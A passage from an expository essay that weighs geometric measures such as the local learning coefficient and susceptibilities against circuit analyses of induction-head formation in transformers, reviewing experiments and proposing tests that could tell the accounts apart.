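When a component joins a circuit, its geometry should change as its causal effect changes. Ji and colleagues tested this by correlating changes in each component's geometry with changes in its ablation effect between neighbouring checkpoints, adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. They then repeated the test, replacing each component's own ablation effect with the median across all 144 components. A geometric measure that singles out a component should correlate much less strongly with this median than with the component's own effect.

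| Measure of geometry | Component's own effect | Model-wide median effect | Own effect, circuit components only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total curvature | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Curvature when scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 |

Total curvature follows the general trend of the model almost exactly as well as it follows the component itself, as the first two columns show. Most of the correlation comes from changes that all the components share. Total curvature does contain some component-specific information, since for 82 per cent of components it matched the component's own effect better than it typically matched the effects of others.

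A component's geometry depends on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues combined weights from different checkpoints into hybrid models to find where changes in total curvature came from. About a fifth of the change came from the component's own weights, and the rest came from the components that supply its input or use its output. A head's curvature can therefore rise a lot while the head itself hardly changes.

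The count of constrained directions is much more specific, but it almost fails for the components in the circuit, which matter most here. Its correlation was only 0.09 within the circuit, compared with 0.47 outside it. This seems to be because components in the circuit grow mainly by having stronger effects along directions that are already constrained. In the earlier example, if the single direction's curvature doubles from 10 to 20, the total curvature also doubles, but the count stays at one half. An LLC that perfectly matched its definition would also miss this kind of growth.

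The measure in the last row of the table is accurate and specific, but its agreement with ablation is not very surprising. It measures how the predictions change when researchers scale a component's output slightly up or down, and ablation scales that same output to zero. The measure is therefore closer to a mild ablation than to a description of the landscape around the component's weights.

The model had to learn the distance back to the last unclosed bracket, and Ji and colleagues also measured how well they could read this distance from the second layer. Their score rose quickly, from 0.23 before training to 0.64 by step 2,000. None of the measures confined to small disturbances followed this improvement. Estimates from the sampler that wandered too far had a correlation of 0.46 with the score over training, but the correlation for changes between neighbouring checkpoints was only 0.02.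 Researchers might therefore be able to use such a measure to detect that something had developed, but not to tell when.

### Heads that back one another up

Redundancy makes ablation unreliable, so geometry would be especially useful if it could detect groups of components that perform the same function. Pythia's first layer has such a group. At step 32,000, removing each of its eight heads separately reduced the model's preference for the right bracket by amounts that added up to only 0.08 logits. Removing all eight together reduced it by 2.80 logits, out of about 3.55.

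Adding up the total curvature of the eight heads didn't reveal this. Changes in the sum correlated with the summed effects of ablating each head separately (0.71), but barely with the effect of ablating them together (0.03). Measuring one head at a time misses the backup, whether by disturbing the head's weights or removing its output.

Measuring the heads as a group helps only a little. If two heads constrain the same direction, their joint LLC should be lower than the sum of their separate LLCs. For example, a loss of (u + v)² has an LLC of 1/2 for each weight alone and also for both together. At step 32,000, when the eight heads were very redundant, their joint estimate was only about 2 per cent lower than the sum. The difference was 5.8 per cent at the end of training, but by then the effects of ablating each head separately added up to most of the effect of ablating all eight together,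 so the heads were no longer very redundant.

A measure designed for pairs of components did slightly better. It records how much changing one component alters the network's response to another, in ways that ordinary curvature doesn't capture. For 43 pairs chosen from the circuit, its correlation with the interaction found by joint ablation was between 0.14 and 0.16 on three new sets of strings, compared with about 0.05 for 43 similar pairs outside the circuit. The difference is small but consistent, though Ji and colleagues had to know the circuit to choose the pairs.

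## Does the geometry bring the circuit about?

When Hoogland and colleagues published *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* in a journal in 2025, they changed "Drives" in the title to "and". The new title fits their evidence better, since they call their results only "suggestive evidence" of a link and leave the causal question to future work.

Circuit researchers have causal evidence because they intervened, for example by clamping parts of the circuit. The geometric account needs a comparable experiment, but it isn't obvious what that would be.

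### What an intervention on geometry would be

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward defines causes in terms of interventions. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention on X may affect Y only through X. Suppose the nurses in a drug trial also persuade the patients who take the drug to exercise. If those patients get better, we can't tell whether the drug helped, because the trial changed two things at once.

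Researchers can change a network's LLC only by changing its architecture, data or weights. Each of these changes also affects the circuit in other ways, which makes the LLC's own effect hard to isolate. New data change what is worth learning, a new architecture changes which circuits are possible, and new weights may already contain part of the circuit.

The LLC could still be a cause of the circuit. Heating a sealed can of gas raises the pressure, even though nobody can change the temperature of a gas without changing how its molecules move. In later work, Woodward argued that an intervention on a quantity like temperature can also change its underlying parts. But the way we change the quantity should make little difference to the effect. Total cholesterol doesn't meet this condition, because its effect on the heart depends on which kind of cholesterol has gone up. The LLC would meet it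 if different ways of raising it by the same amount had similar effects on the circuit.

Rescaling a network's parameters can change some features of the landscape without changing the data or what the network can compute. In the toy circuit, with loss ½(1 − ab)², suppose a = 2u and b = 2v, and training adjusts u and v instead of a and b. The LLC of the solution is still 1/2. But the loss is twice as steep in u as it was in a, and each change in u moves a twice as far, so training runs four times as fast. Starting from the same a and b, the circuit gets halfway in 1.15 units of time instead of 4.6. Quadrupling the learning rate would do the same, so the speedup is hardly surprising, but it is another case in which the timing depends on a feature of the landscape that the LLC does not measure.

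Woodward also allows non-causal explanations. The stability of planetary orbits, for example, depends on space having three dimensions. Nobody could intervene on the number of dimensions, but physicists can calculate what would happen if there were four. If the geometric account is a non-causal explanation, it needs a similar calculation of how learning would differ if the LLC were different. Watanabe's theorem provides one only for Bayesian learners, so even a non-causal explanation depends on experiments with real training.

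### Changing the weight of repeated text

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, made the most direct attempt so far to control the induction circuit through its geometry. They started from susceptibilities, which measure how a head's geometry responds to a small change in the training data. If the table χ contains the susceptibilities, then

dμ = χ dh,

where dh is a small change in the data and dμ is the resulting change in the measurements of the heads. Wang and Murfet solve this equation in reverse: they choose the dμ they want and calculate the smallest dh that would produce it. With one head and one kind of text, this is simple division. If the susceptibility is 0.5, changing the head's measurement by 0.1 takes a change of 0.2 in the data. With many heads and tokens, they use a generalised inverse of the table.

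The calculation is easy for the induction circuit, because the circuit matches the second principal component of the susceptibilities. The best way to strengthen or weaken that component is to reweight each token in proportion to its score on the component. Tokens in repeated sequences have strongly negative scores. In one passage about an enzyme, rare biological terms had the most negative scores, starting from their second appearance.

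Wang and Murfet then trained new copies of the two-layer language model on text they had scored in this way. The tokens with the most negative scores counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual in the loss. Tokens with positive scores kept their usual weight, and tokens in between got intermediate weights. They trained four models for each weighting. To limit the computation, they scored only enough text for about 4,000 training steps and reused it for up to about 20,000, but the scoring still took about 500 times as much computation as training one model.

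With a weight of 0, the models formed almost no induction heads. With weights of 2 and 4, the heads formed earlier than usual and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head, sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Wang and Murfet also compared one model of each kind on the original text. The model with normal weights had the lowest loss, so the extra induction seems to have made other predictions worse.

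The experiment shows that susceptibilities can find the text an induction circuit depends on, but it is much weaker evidence that geometry helps to form the circuit. A token with a weight of 0 contributes nothing to the gradient, so copying would have done little to reduce those models' training loss, and the circuit account also predicts that they wouldn't learn to do it. Aoyama and colleagues had already found that the heads form only when text repeats often and reliably enough. A useful comparison would be to reweight tokens chosen by a simple rule, such as the second token of any repeated pair. If that worked equally well, the geometry would have served only to find repeated text.

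### Choosing between two algorithms

Wang and Murfet's other main experiment is a better test of the free energy explanation, because it involves two algorithms with equal loss. In this task, borrowed from Li and colleagues, a transformer reads a sequence of up to 40 round brackets and reports whether they are properly nested. The training data leave out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but isn't nested, such as "))((". A model can therefore get all the training data right either by checking the nesting (the Nested rule) or by only checking that the two counts are equal (the Equal-Count rule). The left-out sequences show which rule a model has learned, since Nested rejects them all and Equal-Count accepts them all.

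Since free energy favours the lower LLC when losses are equal, Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise the LLC of one algorithm more than that of the other. They measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 examples in models that had learned each rule, and two kinds of example stood out:

- **Almost nested** sequences are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". Adding more of them should raise the LLC of Nested.
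- **Almost equal** sequences have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and closing brackets are ahead for most of the sequence, as in ")())". Adding more of them should raise the LLC of Equal-Count.

Both rules reject all of these sequences, so none directly supports one rule over the other. Wang and Murfet generated thousands more of each kind, replaced other negative examples with them, and trained 100 models on each version of the data. A model that scores 0 on the left-out sequences uses Equal-Count, and one that scores 1 uses Nested.

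| Training data | Intended change in LLCs | Measured change in LLCs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested sequences | Nested rises | Nested rises, Equal-Count hardly changes | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal sequences | Equal-Count rises | Both fall, Nested by much more | 0.497 |

With more almost-nested sequences, all 100 models learned Equal-Count. With more almost-equal sequences, the scores shifted towards Nested as intended. The LLCs did not move as planned, but the difference between them still changed in Nested's favour, and the formula depends only on that difference. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data may have been too large for a calculation that assumes infinitesimal ones.

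This is a predictive success for susceptibilities, since the two rules agree on every training example. But the results on the original data are hard to reconcile with the free energy explanation. Some of those models learned Equal-Count and others learned Nested, even though they differed only in their starting weights and the order of their data. The dataset had 200,000 examples, so a Bayesian learner would favour the algorithm with the lower LLC by about 200,000 to 1 if the LLCs differed by 1, and by about 450 to 1 if they differed by 0.5. Unless the two algorithms had almost exactly the same free energy, gradient descent did not select between them as a Bayesian learner would.

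### Data as a common cause

Changing the data might affect the geometry and the algorithm separately, since both depend on the loss, which the data help determine. The slope of the loss guides gradient descent towards one algorithm or another, and the flatness of the loss around a finished solution determines the LLC. New data could therefore be a common cause of a new algorithm and a new LLC, even if the LLC has no influence on training.

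Two simpler experiments in the same paper show how directly data shape the geometry. Wang and Murfet drew a map that places tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. Long runs of spaces form a distinct strip they call a "fin". When they shortened these runs in the training text, the fin lost its shape. When they replaced half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets, a similar fin appeared for brackets and other delimiters. They chose both changes by looking at the map, without solving the equation.

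The bracket results have a plausible explanation that doesn't involve the LLC. According to the paper, Wang and Murfet kept an almost-equal sequence only if, at every point, closing brackets had been ahead for at least as many steps as opening ones. Every added sequence must therefore start with a closing bracket. No nested sequence does, so a model can reject all the added sequences by looking at the first bracket. The new data therefore favor a check that is part of Nested but not of Equal-Count.

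This also means that the average score of 0.497 can't show on its own how many models learned Nested. By symmetry, half of all sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets start with a closing one. A model that counted brackets and rejected any sequence starting with a closing one would therefore get just over half of the longest left-out sequences right, without checking the nesting any further.

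An almost-nested sequence is correctly nested until the last two brackets. Training on more examples of this kind rewards accurate counting, and once a model counts accurately, checking the nesting does not lower the loss further. Nobody has tested these explanations, but they refer only to which partial skills lower the loss.

Researchers could try to distinguish between the two possibilities by finding several changes to the data that shift the LLCs by the same amount but reward different partial skills. If the LLC matters in its own right, each change should have a similar effect on which algorithm the models learn. Total cholesterol fails this kind of test, because the same change in the total can affect heart disease risk differently depending on which type of cholesterol changed.

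### More data or more training

Wang and Murfet's reasoning assumes that gradient descent finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour, which they acknowledge is a hypothesis. But a Bayesian learner switches solutions only when it receives more data, whereas gradient descent can do so while reusing the same data.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* compares them in a network small enough for some exact calculations. The network takes six numbers, only one of which is non-zero at a time, compresses them into two, and then reconstructs all six. In effect, it assigns each input an arrow in a plane. In good solutions, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. With a pentagon, the network represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, while with a hexagon it represents all six.

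| Solution | Loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The hexagon's LLC is higher by 1.5 because it pins down three more numbers: the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and a bias. Chen and colleagues also took into account that their Bayesian learner started with a preference for small weights, which adds about 2.75 to the hexagon's free energy relative to the pentagon's. The learner should therefore switch from the pentagon to the hexagon when

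0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + 2.75,

which happens at about 601 examples. Without the last term, the answer would be about 445, so the smaller terms matter at this scale. When Chen and colleagues sampled weights as a Bayesian learner would, the switch came between 600 and 700 examples. This is impressive support for the formula, though the network has only 18 weights, a size at which Vaintrob also accepts the theory.

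Chen and colleagues used gradient descent to train networks on 1,000 examples, enough for a Bayesian learner to prefer the hexagon. The networks moved between different kinds of square, or from a square to a pentagon, but none moved from a pentagon to a hexagon. They say that such a move may be possible but rare. More generally, a region of high loss can separate two solutions, and a Bayesian learner doesn't have to cross it. The number of examples stayed fixed during each run, so an increase in data can't explain the transitions that did happen.

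Chen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of transition need not be related, but they propose a weaker link. According to their "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", whenever gradient descent moves from one solution to another, a Bayesian learner would make the same move at some number of examples. If they are right, researchers could use the Bayesian theory to identify which moves are possible, but not to predict which ones training will make or when. For two of the observed moves, they couldn't tell whether a matching Bayesian transition exists, because it would happen with so little data that the formula is unreliable.

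All the observed moves lowered the loss and raised the estimated LLC, as the hypothesis predicts. But in this network, solutions with a lower loss mostly have a higher LLC. Since gradient descent lowers the loss, it would usually end up at a higher LLC even if the LLC had no influence on it.

If free energy governed training, it might also predict how long a transition takes. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested this by analogy with chemical reactions, whose rates depend exponentially on activation energy. Of 500 small networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, 168 grokked. The time each took to go from memorising to generalising was only weakly related to its change in free energy, though in the expected direction. In 60 networks of the kind that Chen and colleagues studied, the direction of the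 relationship depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions.

These weak results are unsurprising because Lakkapragada compared only the beginning and end states, while the rate of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the barrier between the starting materials and the products. Measuring the barriers is left to future work.

### A solution that appears and then fades

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applied the free energy explanation to a much larger network, a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights. Each prompt contained 16 input-output pairs that followed a linear rule with eight coefficients, with some noise added. The model had to predict each output from its input and the earlier pairs. In most of the experiments, the rules came from a fixed list, so the model could either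 memorise the list and work out which rule fits the examples, or use ridge regression, a general method that estimates any rule from the examples. Memorising gives better predictions in training but fails on rules that aren't on the list.

The solution the model learned depended on the length of the list:

| Rules on the list | Course of training |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | The model went straight to memorising |
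| 16 to 128 | It approached the general method, then switched to memorising |
| 362 or more | It approached the general method and stayed there |

Lists of other lengths gave intermediate results.

Carroll and colleagues explain this with the free energy formula. With a very short list, memorising has a lower loss and a lower LLC, so the model should memorise from the start. As the list grows, memorising becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks. The model should then use the general method first and switch to memorising later, with the switch coming later for longer lists.

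Their measurements mostly agree. The LLC of the memorising models rose with the length of the list and passed that of the general method at around the lengths where the temporary general solution began to appear. The loss on new rules, which is lowest when the model is closest to the general method, reached its minimum at step 2,570 with 16 rules and at step 14,700 with 128. This is the best evidence from a transformer that loss and LLC together can predict the order in which solutions appear.

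The LLC comparison has two weaknesses. It assumes that the general method's LLC, which was measured in models trained on very long or unlimited lists, would be the same in models trained on short lists. The LLC of the memorising models also stopped rising beyond 32 rules, which surprised Carroll and colleagues and may mean that those models had not fully memorised the list.

Carroll and colleagues use the formula only qualitatively, and a rough calculation shows that it would predict the transition far too early. Four examples determine only about half of a rule with eight coefficients, so the general method has a squared error of about 4 on the next prediction. A model that has memorised all 128 possible rules has usually identified the right one by then, so its error is close to the noise level of 0.125. Averaged over the 16 predictions, this difference alone adds about 0.25 to the general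 method's loss. Even if the LLCs differed by 1,000, which is probably a large overestimate, a Bayesian learner would switch to memorising after about 43,000 prompts. The transformer was trained on that many in its first 42 steps, but it didn't start to move away from the general method until step 14,700. The formula leaves out the time gradient descent takes to build the memorising solution, which presumably explains the delay.

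The same trade-off doesn't explain grokking, in which a network replaces a memorised solution with a simpler one that has the same loss. Carroll and colleagues note that the smaller terms of the free energy formula could allow this change. They suspect that gradient descent follows its own undiscovered selection principle, in which loss and the LLC are major factors.

The long lists are the clearest sign that any such principle differs from the Bayesian one. Memorising has a lower loss than the general method for any finite list, so a Bayesian learner would eventually switch to it. With 362 or more rules, the transformers were still using the general method after 150,000 steps and about 154 million prompts. Carroll and colleagues reach no firm conclusion about why. They consider whether the networks were too small, needed more training or had lost the ability to change, or whether gradient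 descent selects solutions differently from a Bayesian learner.

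## What agreement between the accounts would show

The geometric and circuit accounts agree in many experiments, but these agreements can't simply be added up, because some kinds would appear whichever view of the two accounts is right. The accounts can agree about when a change happens, which heads it involves, how it responds to an intervention, what follows mathematically from what, and what a new training run will do.

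| Kind of agreement | If the accounts answer different questions | If they are levels of one explanation | If they compete | Can it tell the views apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing: both change at the same step | Expected, since both describe the same training run | Expected | Expected, since a by-product changes along with its cause | No |
| Location: both pick out the same heads | Allowed but not required | Expected | Expected if the heads that learn most also change the geometry most | Hardly, though a clear mismatch would count against the levels view |
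| Intervention: both respond alike to an experiment | Expected for new data or a new architecture, which affect both | Expected for every intervention | Should fail when an experiment changes one and holds the other fixed | Yes, if anyone can do that |
| Derivation: one follows mathematically from the other | Surprising | The central claim | Ends the rivalry or makes one account redundant | Yes, for the quantities derived |
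| Prediction: one forecasts the other's results on new runs | Possible through a common cause | Expected | The better account should forecast well alone, and the other should add nothing | Only if researchers compare the two forecasts |

Most of the published evidence on induction concerns timing and location, the two kinds that do least to separate the views.

### Matching dates by chance

Hoogland and colleagues' LLC curve has boundaries at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 of a 50,000-step run. If a property unrelated to the geometry changed at a random step, how likely would that step be to fall near a boundary?

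A step counts as near a boundary if it is within 10 per cent of the boundary's step. This calculation assumes that the event falls between steps 100 and 50,000, with equal probability for equal distances on a logarithmic scale. The range is then ln(50,000/100), or 6.21 units long. The window around each boundary runs from 0.9 to 1.1 times its step, so its length is ln(1.1/0.9), or 0.20. The four windows cover 0.80 units, so the chance of a match is 0.80/6.21, or 0.13.

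With a margin of 25 per cent, each window is 0.51 units long. The windows around 6,500 and 8,500 now overlap, so the four together cover 1.80 units, and the chance of a match is 0.29. A researcher who tries ten independent measures at this margin has a probability of 0.97 (1 − 0.71¹⁰) of finding at least one match. At the stricter margin, the probability is still 0.75.

The logarithmic scale makes little difference, since giving every step the same probability also gives 0.13 and 0.29. The starting point matters more, because the chances rise to 0.17 and 0.39 if nothing of interest can happen before step 500. The calculation also assumes that each measure changes at one definite step, that the measures are independent, and that nobody adjusted the boundaries after seeing the other results. Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions, because previous-token attention, prefix matching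 and in-context learning all involve the same circuit. Three matches among them are therefore little more evidence than one.

Many matches would be much harder to dismiss, because the probability of seven or more of ten independent measures matching by chance at the looser margin is under one per cent. To judge a set of matches, readers therefore need to know how many measures the researchers tried, including the ones that matched nothing.

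A change during a stage is also not necessarily a match, because the stages cover the whole run and every change happens during one of them. Hoogland and colleagues report real matches near step 900, for bigrams and the use of position, but these don't directly involve induction. *Embryology of a Language Model* provides the best match for the circuit itself. It notes that the future induction heads began to connect more quickly with the previous-token heads at around step 8,500.

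Repeating the run with new random seeds is of limited help, because the training settings largely determine when each event happens. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers with identical settings on an artificial language, and induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400 in all of them. If two unrelated events with such regular timing happened close together in one run, they would do so in every run. A better test is whether runs with a later LLC boundary also form the circuit later.

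Even that would not identify the mechanism. In Howe's runs, the time when a previous-token head formed had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the time when induction appeared, but so did the time when the loss crossed a well-chosen threshold. Any measure that closely tracks the loss will pass this test, so an LLC curve might pass it without containing any information about heads.

### Independent methods

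Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, discusses why scientists trust a result more when several methods reach it, a practice that goes back at least to Aristotle. One of the chapter's epigraphs is a remark by the biologist Richard Levins: "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Agreement between methods strengthens a result only if the methods are independent.

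Suppose a method flags 80 per cent of the heads that belong to a circuit and 10 per cent of those that don't. A flag makes the odds that a head belongs to the circuit 8 times higher. A second flag, from a method with the same error rates but independent mistakes, multiplies the odds by 8 again, for a total of 64. If the second method always makes the same mistakes as the first, the total stays at 8.

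Geometric and circuit measures both ultimately depend on how the model's predictions respond to its weights, but some pairs of them are much more independent than others. Total curvature and ablation are closely related, because both grow when later components rely heavily on a head's output. The whole-model LLC and the prefix-matching score have much less in common, because the score is computed from attention patterns on repeated random tokens and the LLC estimator doesn't measure attention. A match between those two is therefore stronger evidence than a match between curvature and ablation, even if the correlation is lower.

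The LLC and the circuit scores have sometimes disagreed. The LLC fell in a one-layer model that couldn't form the circuit, and in some two-layer runs the circuit formed without a fall in the LLC. These failures make the LLC a less reliable detector of the circuit, but they also show that its agreement with the circuit scores in other runs was not guaranteed.

A new method adds the most evidence when it would give a different result if the earlier methods agreed for some reason other than being correct. Refined LLCs and susceptibilities both come from sampling weights around the same checkpoint, so agreement between them does little to rule out a fault in the sampler. Following the heads through training can rule out a mistake that no analysis of the finished model would reveal. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks develop, gives the example of neurons that respond to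 one class of image. Researchers once hoped these neurons would explain how image classifiers work, but the neurons turned out to be left over from early training. A geometric measure that singles out a head in a finished model could similarly reflect what the head did earlier in training rather than what it does now.

### Common causes

In 1956 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach formalised the idea that when two events keep happening together, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1999) gives the example of two geysers a mile apart that erupt irregularly but nearly always at the same time, probably because they share an underground source.

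A common cause "screens off" its effects from each other, which means they are no longer correlated once we take the cause into account. Suppose the underground pressure surges in one hour out of ten, and each geyser erupts with probability 0.8 in those hours and 0.05 in the rest. Both geysers then erupt in 6.6 per cent of hours, compared with 1.6 per cent if they were unrelated. But if we already know the pressure has surged, learning that one geyser has erupted doesn't help us predict the other.

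For induction, the geometry might help cause the circuit to form, the circuit might change the geometry, or the data and the loss might produce both. On the levels view, the change in geometry and the formation of the circuit could also be one event under two descriptions. Then no cause would need to connect them, and Reichenbach's principle wouldn't apply, because it covers only distinct events. Even strong correlations can't distinguish between these possibilities.

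Correlations over time are especially weak evidence. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that bread prices in Britain and the sea level in Venice have both risen for centuries, so they are correlated even though neither affects the other and they need no common cause. Nearly everything about a network also drifts during training. Across the components of Pythia-1B, the median correlation over training between total curvature and ablation effect was 0.59. The median fell to 0.15 when Ji and colleagues adjusted both quantities for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. They therefore rely more on changes between neighbouring checkpoints.

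Another of their results looks like screening off but is weak evidence for it. The correlation between changes in total curvature and changes in the ablation effect fell from 0.51 to 0.07 after they adjusted for the effect of slightly scaling a component's output. This scaling is a mild form of ablation, so holding its effect fixed is close to holding the ablation effect itself fixed, which would remove the correlation whatever had caused it.

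### Interventions and derivations

Interventions can better distinguish the three views, but only if they separate things that normally change together. Wang and Murfet's reweighting of repeated text changed the circuit, and under any of the three views we would expect it to change the geometry too.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes a more discriminating experiment that varied the timing of the intervention. It used a geometric measure of how the losses on two tokens change together when the sampler disturbs the weights. For tokens in induction patterns, strongly negative values mean that their losses rise and fall together, which suggests that the model is learning a common rule for them. The experimenters gave these tokens extra weight during short windows of training. In early windows, when the measure was more positive, this delayed the induction heads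 or prevented them from forming. In later windows, when the measure was falling fast, it made them form sooner. The heads' scores rose rapidly during the windows at steps 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500.

Surprisingly, more induction text can prevent induction, and the geometric measure indicated when this would happen. This is much better evidence than a matching date. The circuit account may also be able to explain this. Before any previous-token head has formed, extra weight on repeated tokens might reward a different way of predicting them, which then interferes with the circuit. Nobody has reported whether the previous-token score would have picked out the same windows. If it would, the experiment gives no reason to prefer either account.

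Derivations are rarer. Besides Lavie and colleagues' theory of the previous-token head, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) derives a loss landscape from a simplified model of a whole induction circuit. The model has five variables. One of them, δ, sets how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token. At position i, this attention is

e^δ / (i + e^δ − 1),

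so at position 10 it rises from 0.10 when δ is 0 to 0.69 when δ is 3. Another variable, β, sets how strongly the second layer favours matching tokens. The remaining variables control how much each source of information contributes to the prediction. The derivation assumes that the network adjusts these quickly, which leaves a landscape with only two dimensions, δ and β.

This landscape is flat near the origin, drops sharply when δ and β are both around 1, and then flattens out again. The flat regions correspond to the plateaus before and after the sudden fall in the training loss. The two accounts agree here because the axes of the landscape are the strengths of the circuit's parts. This agreement supports the levels view for the shape of this landscape. It doesn't extend to the LLC, which the derivation doesn't use. It also can't explain why the network builds this circuit, because the derivation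 starts from the circuit.

### Forecasting new runs

A forecast fixed in advance avoids the problem of searching for matches, because researchers can't choose the measure or the margin afterwards. Howe made such a forecast for induction, using a rule based on a circuit measure. When a first-layer head's previous-token score reached 0.10, the rule predicted that induction would arrive between 825 and 1,125 steps later. Howe then froze the rule and tested it on new runs. The prediction was right in all ten runs of a wider model trained on less repetitive text, and in nine of ten runs on a new artificial language.

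The loss threshold ranked the original runs as well as the previous-token head did, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps, compared with 975 for the head, so it mostly detected the transition as it was happening.

Howe also trained models that could not learn induction, either because they had one layer or because their text contained no repetition. The rule correctly raised no alarms on these models. Howe then designed a language in which the previous token helps with prediction even without repetition. In this language, the rule gave false alarms on all ten models that couldn't learn induction, so part of the circuit can evidently form for reasons unrelated to induction. Also requiring an early improvement in copying removed the false alarms.

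The fixed delay worked only while training ran at a similar pace. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long. Across 80 runs, the alarm came after about 84 per cent of the time induction took to appear, and a rule based on this proportion was right in all five runs of another blind test. Howe can't explain the proportion. All the runs used small models and artificial languages.

No one has put the LLC through a comparable test, and Howe describes its use so far as retrospective. The fall in LM3 would probably be a poor predictor, giving a false alarm in the one-layer model and no alarm in some of the two-layer runs. A refined LLC might do better, but to show that it adds information, it would have to improve on forecasts from the previous-token score and the loss.

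Existing public models are of little use for this. The five Pythia models that Howe examined all went through the transition at about 2.1 billion tokens, as expected from their shared batch size and context length. Researchers need many runs of the same model, ideally including some in which the circuit cannot form.

### Disagreements

The induction results also contain disagreements, and these may be more useful than another matching date.

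The circuit started to form before the stages that the LLC curve assigns to it. *Embryology of a Language Model* reports that the connection between the circuit's heads strengthened gradually from about step 2,000. The heads' susceptibilities to induction patterns began to change around then, slowly at first and then rapidly sometime before step 10,000. So the susceptibilities, a finer geometric measure, agree with the circuit's timing where the whole-model LLC does not. That is encouraging for the levels view, as long as researchers don't just switch to whichever geometric measure matches.

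The direction of change in LM3 is harder to explain. The LLC rose by 26.4 in LM1 and 22.5 in LM2, fell by 1.57 in LM3 and rose by 8.62 in LM4. If each new part of a circuit places more constraints on the weights, the LLC should have risen in LM3, when the previous-token heads began to form. The fall is small; with the sampler's settings, it means the disturbed weights raised the loss by about 0.07 nats less than before. But it appeared in all five of Hoogland and colleagues' runs, so it is unlikely to be noise. Something else in the network may have become simpler at the same time, in which case the fall is not a sign of the circuit.

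LM5 is a stage with no known mechanism. The loss fell by 0.34 nats, nearly as much as the 0.40 in LM4, so the model was still learning a good deal. The susceptibility map also changed. By step 17,500, one end of the "fin" formed by runs of spaces was attached to the rest of the map, and the other end joined later. Either circuit researchers have missed a mechanism, or the model improved through many small changes that don't amount to one.

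Such results would test some of the three views more than others. The view that the accounts answer different questions is compatible with almost any disagreement, so agreement does little to support it. The levels view implies that someone should be able to explain each mismatch, so an unexplained mismatch would count more heavily against it, and agreement would support it more.

### Tests that could separate the views

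Several experiments would be more informative than another comparison of curves. No published study appears to have carried out the ones below in full.

Researchers could measure the LLC while holding part of the circuit fixed. The clamping experiments in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* recorded the loss but not the LLC. A new experiment could usefully compare the network that had only matching left to learn with the one that had only copying left. If the LLC reflects the mechanism, the two networks should have different LLCs at equal loss. If they don't, the LLC may just be following the loss. Researchers would have to estimate the LLC of the same set of weights in both networks, because clamping cuts some weights off from the predictions, and those weights then contribute nothing to the LLC.

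In the same study, the experimenters also trained the network with only one second-layer head active, once for each of the eight heads, from the same starting weights. Every version learned the task, but at different times. The data and the design were the same throughout, so if an LLC boundary marks the circuit's formation, it should shift with the time each version learned the task.

One test is to change when the induction circuit forms without changing the rest of training. Olsson and colleagues made induction arrive earlier by modifying how attention heads compute their keys. If the boundary at step 8,500 in Hoogland and colleagues' model marks the formation of induction, the same modification should make that boundary come earlier. The boundary at step 900, when the model finishes learning bigrams, should stay roughly where it is. If both move by the same proportion, the modification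 has probably just sped up training.

By the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, doubling the batch size should make induction heads form after about 23 per cent fewer steps but 55 per cent more tokens. If an LLC boundary marks the formation of these heads, it should shift by the same amounts. The boundary would come after half as many steps if it depended only on the number of tokens processed, and after the same number of steps if it depended only on the number of updates.

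Researchers could calculate the LLC in a network like the one Muşat and colleagues trained, in which only the three quantities that make up the induction circuit could change. With so few variables, researchers could measure the low-loss volume directly, without a sampler. If no change in this volume corresponds to the LLC's fall during LM3, that fall probably comes from something outside the circuit.

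Researchers could test whether the two accounts agree by using geometry to predict an unknown circuit. The discovery of the multigram circuit came close to this, but the researchers began with a hypothesis about how the layers cooperate. The fin would be a better test case, because geometry revealed it and nobody has fully explained it. Tokens further out along the fin tend to follow longer runs of spaces, up to 665 in one case, which suggests that the model counts them. Researchers could use the susceptibilities to name the heads involved and state how ablating them should change the model's predictions after long and short runs of spaces. A separate team could then look for the circuit without seeing what the first team had predicted.

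A correct answer would be hard to get by luck. If the circuit had exactly three of the 16 heads, a random guess of three would name all of them about once in 560 tries, and at least two of them about 7 per cent of the time. But *Embryology of a Language Model* warns that the fin doesn't obviously depend on a small set of heads. The researchers would therefore have to decide beforehand what would count as failure, allowing for the possibility that there is no compact circuit.

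*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive pretraining, is a good model for registering such predictions. It recorded every measure, threshold and expected direction before the relevant data existed, and set aside three replication seeds that nobody was allowed to inspect. It reports that two of the seven results it had specified as refutations occurred.

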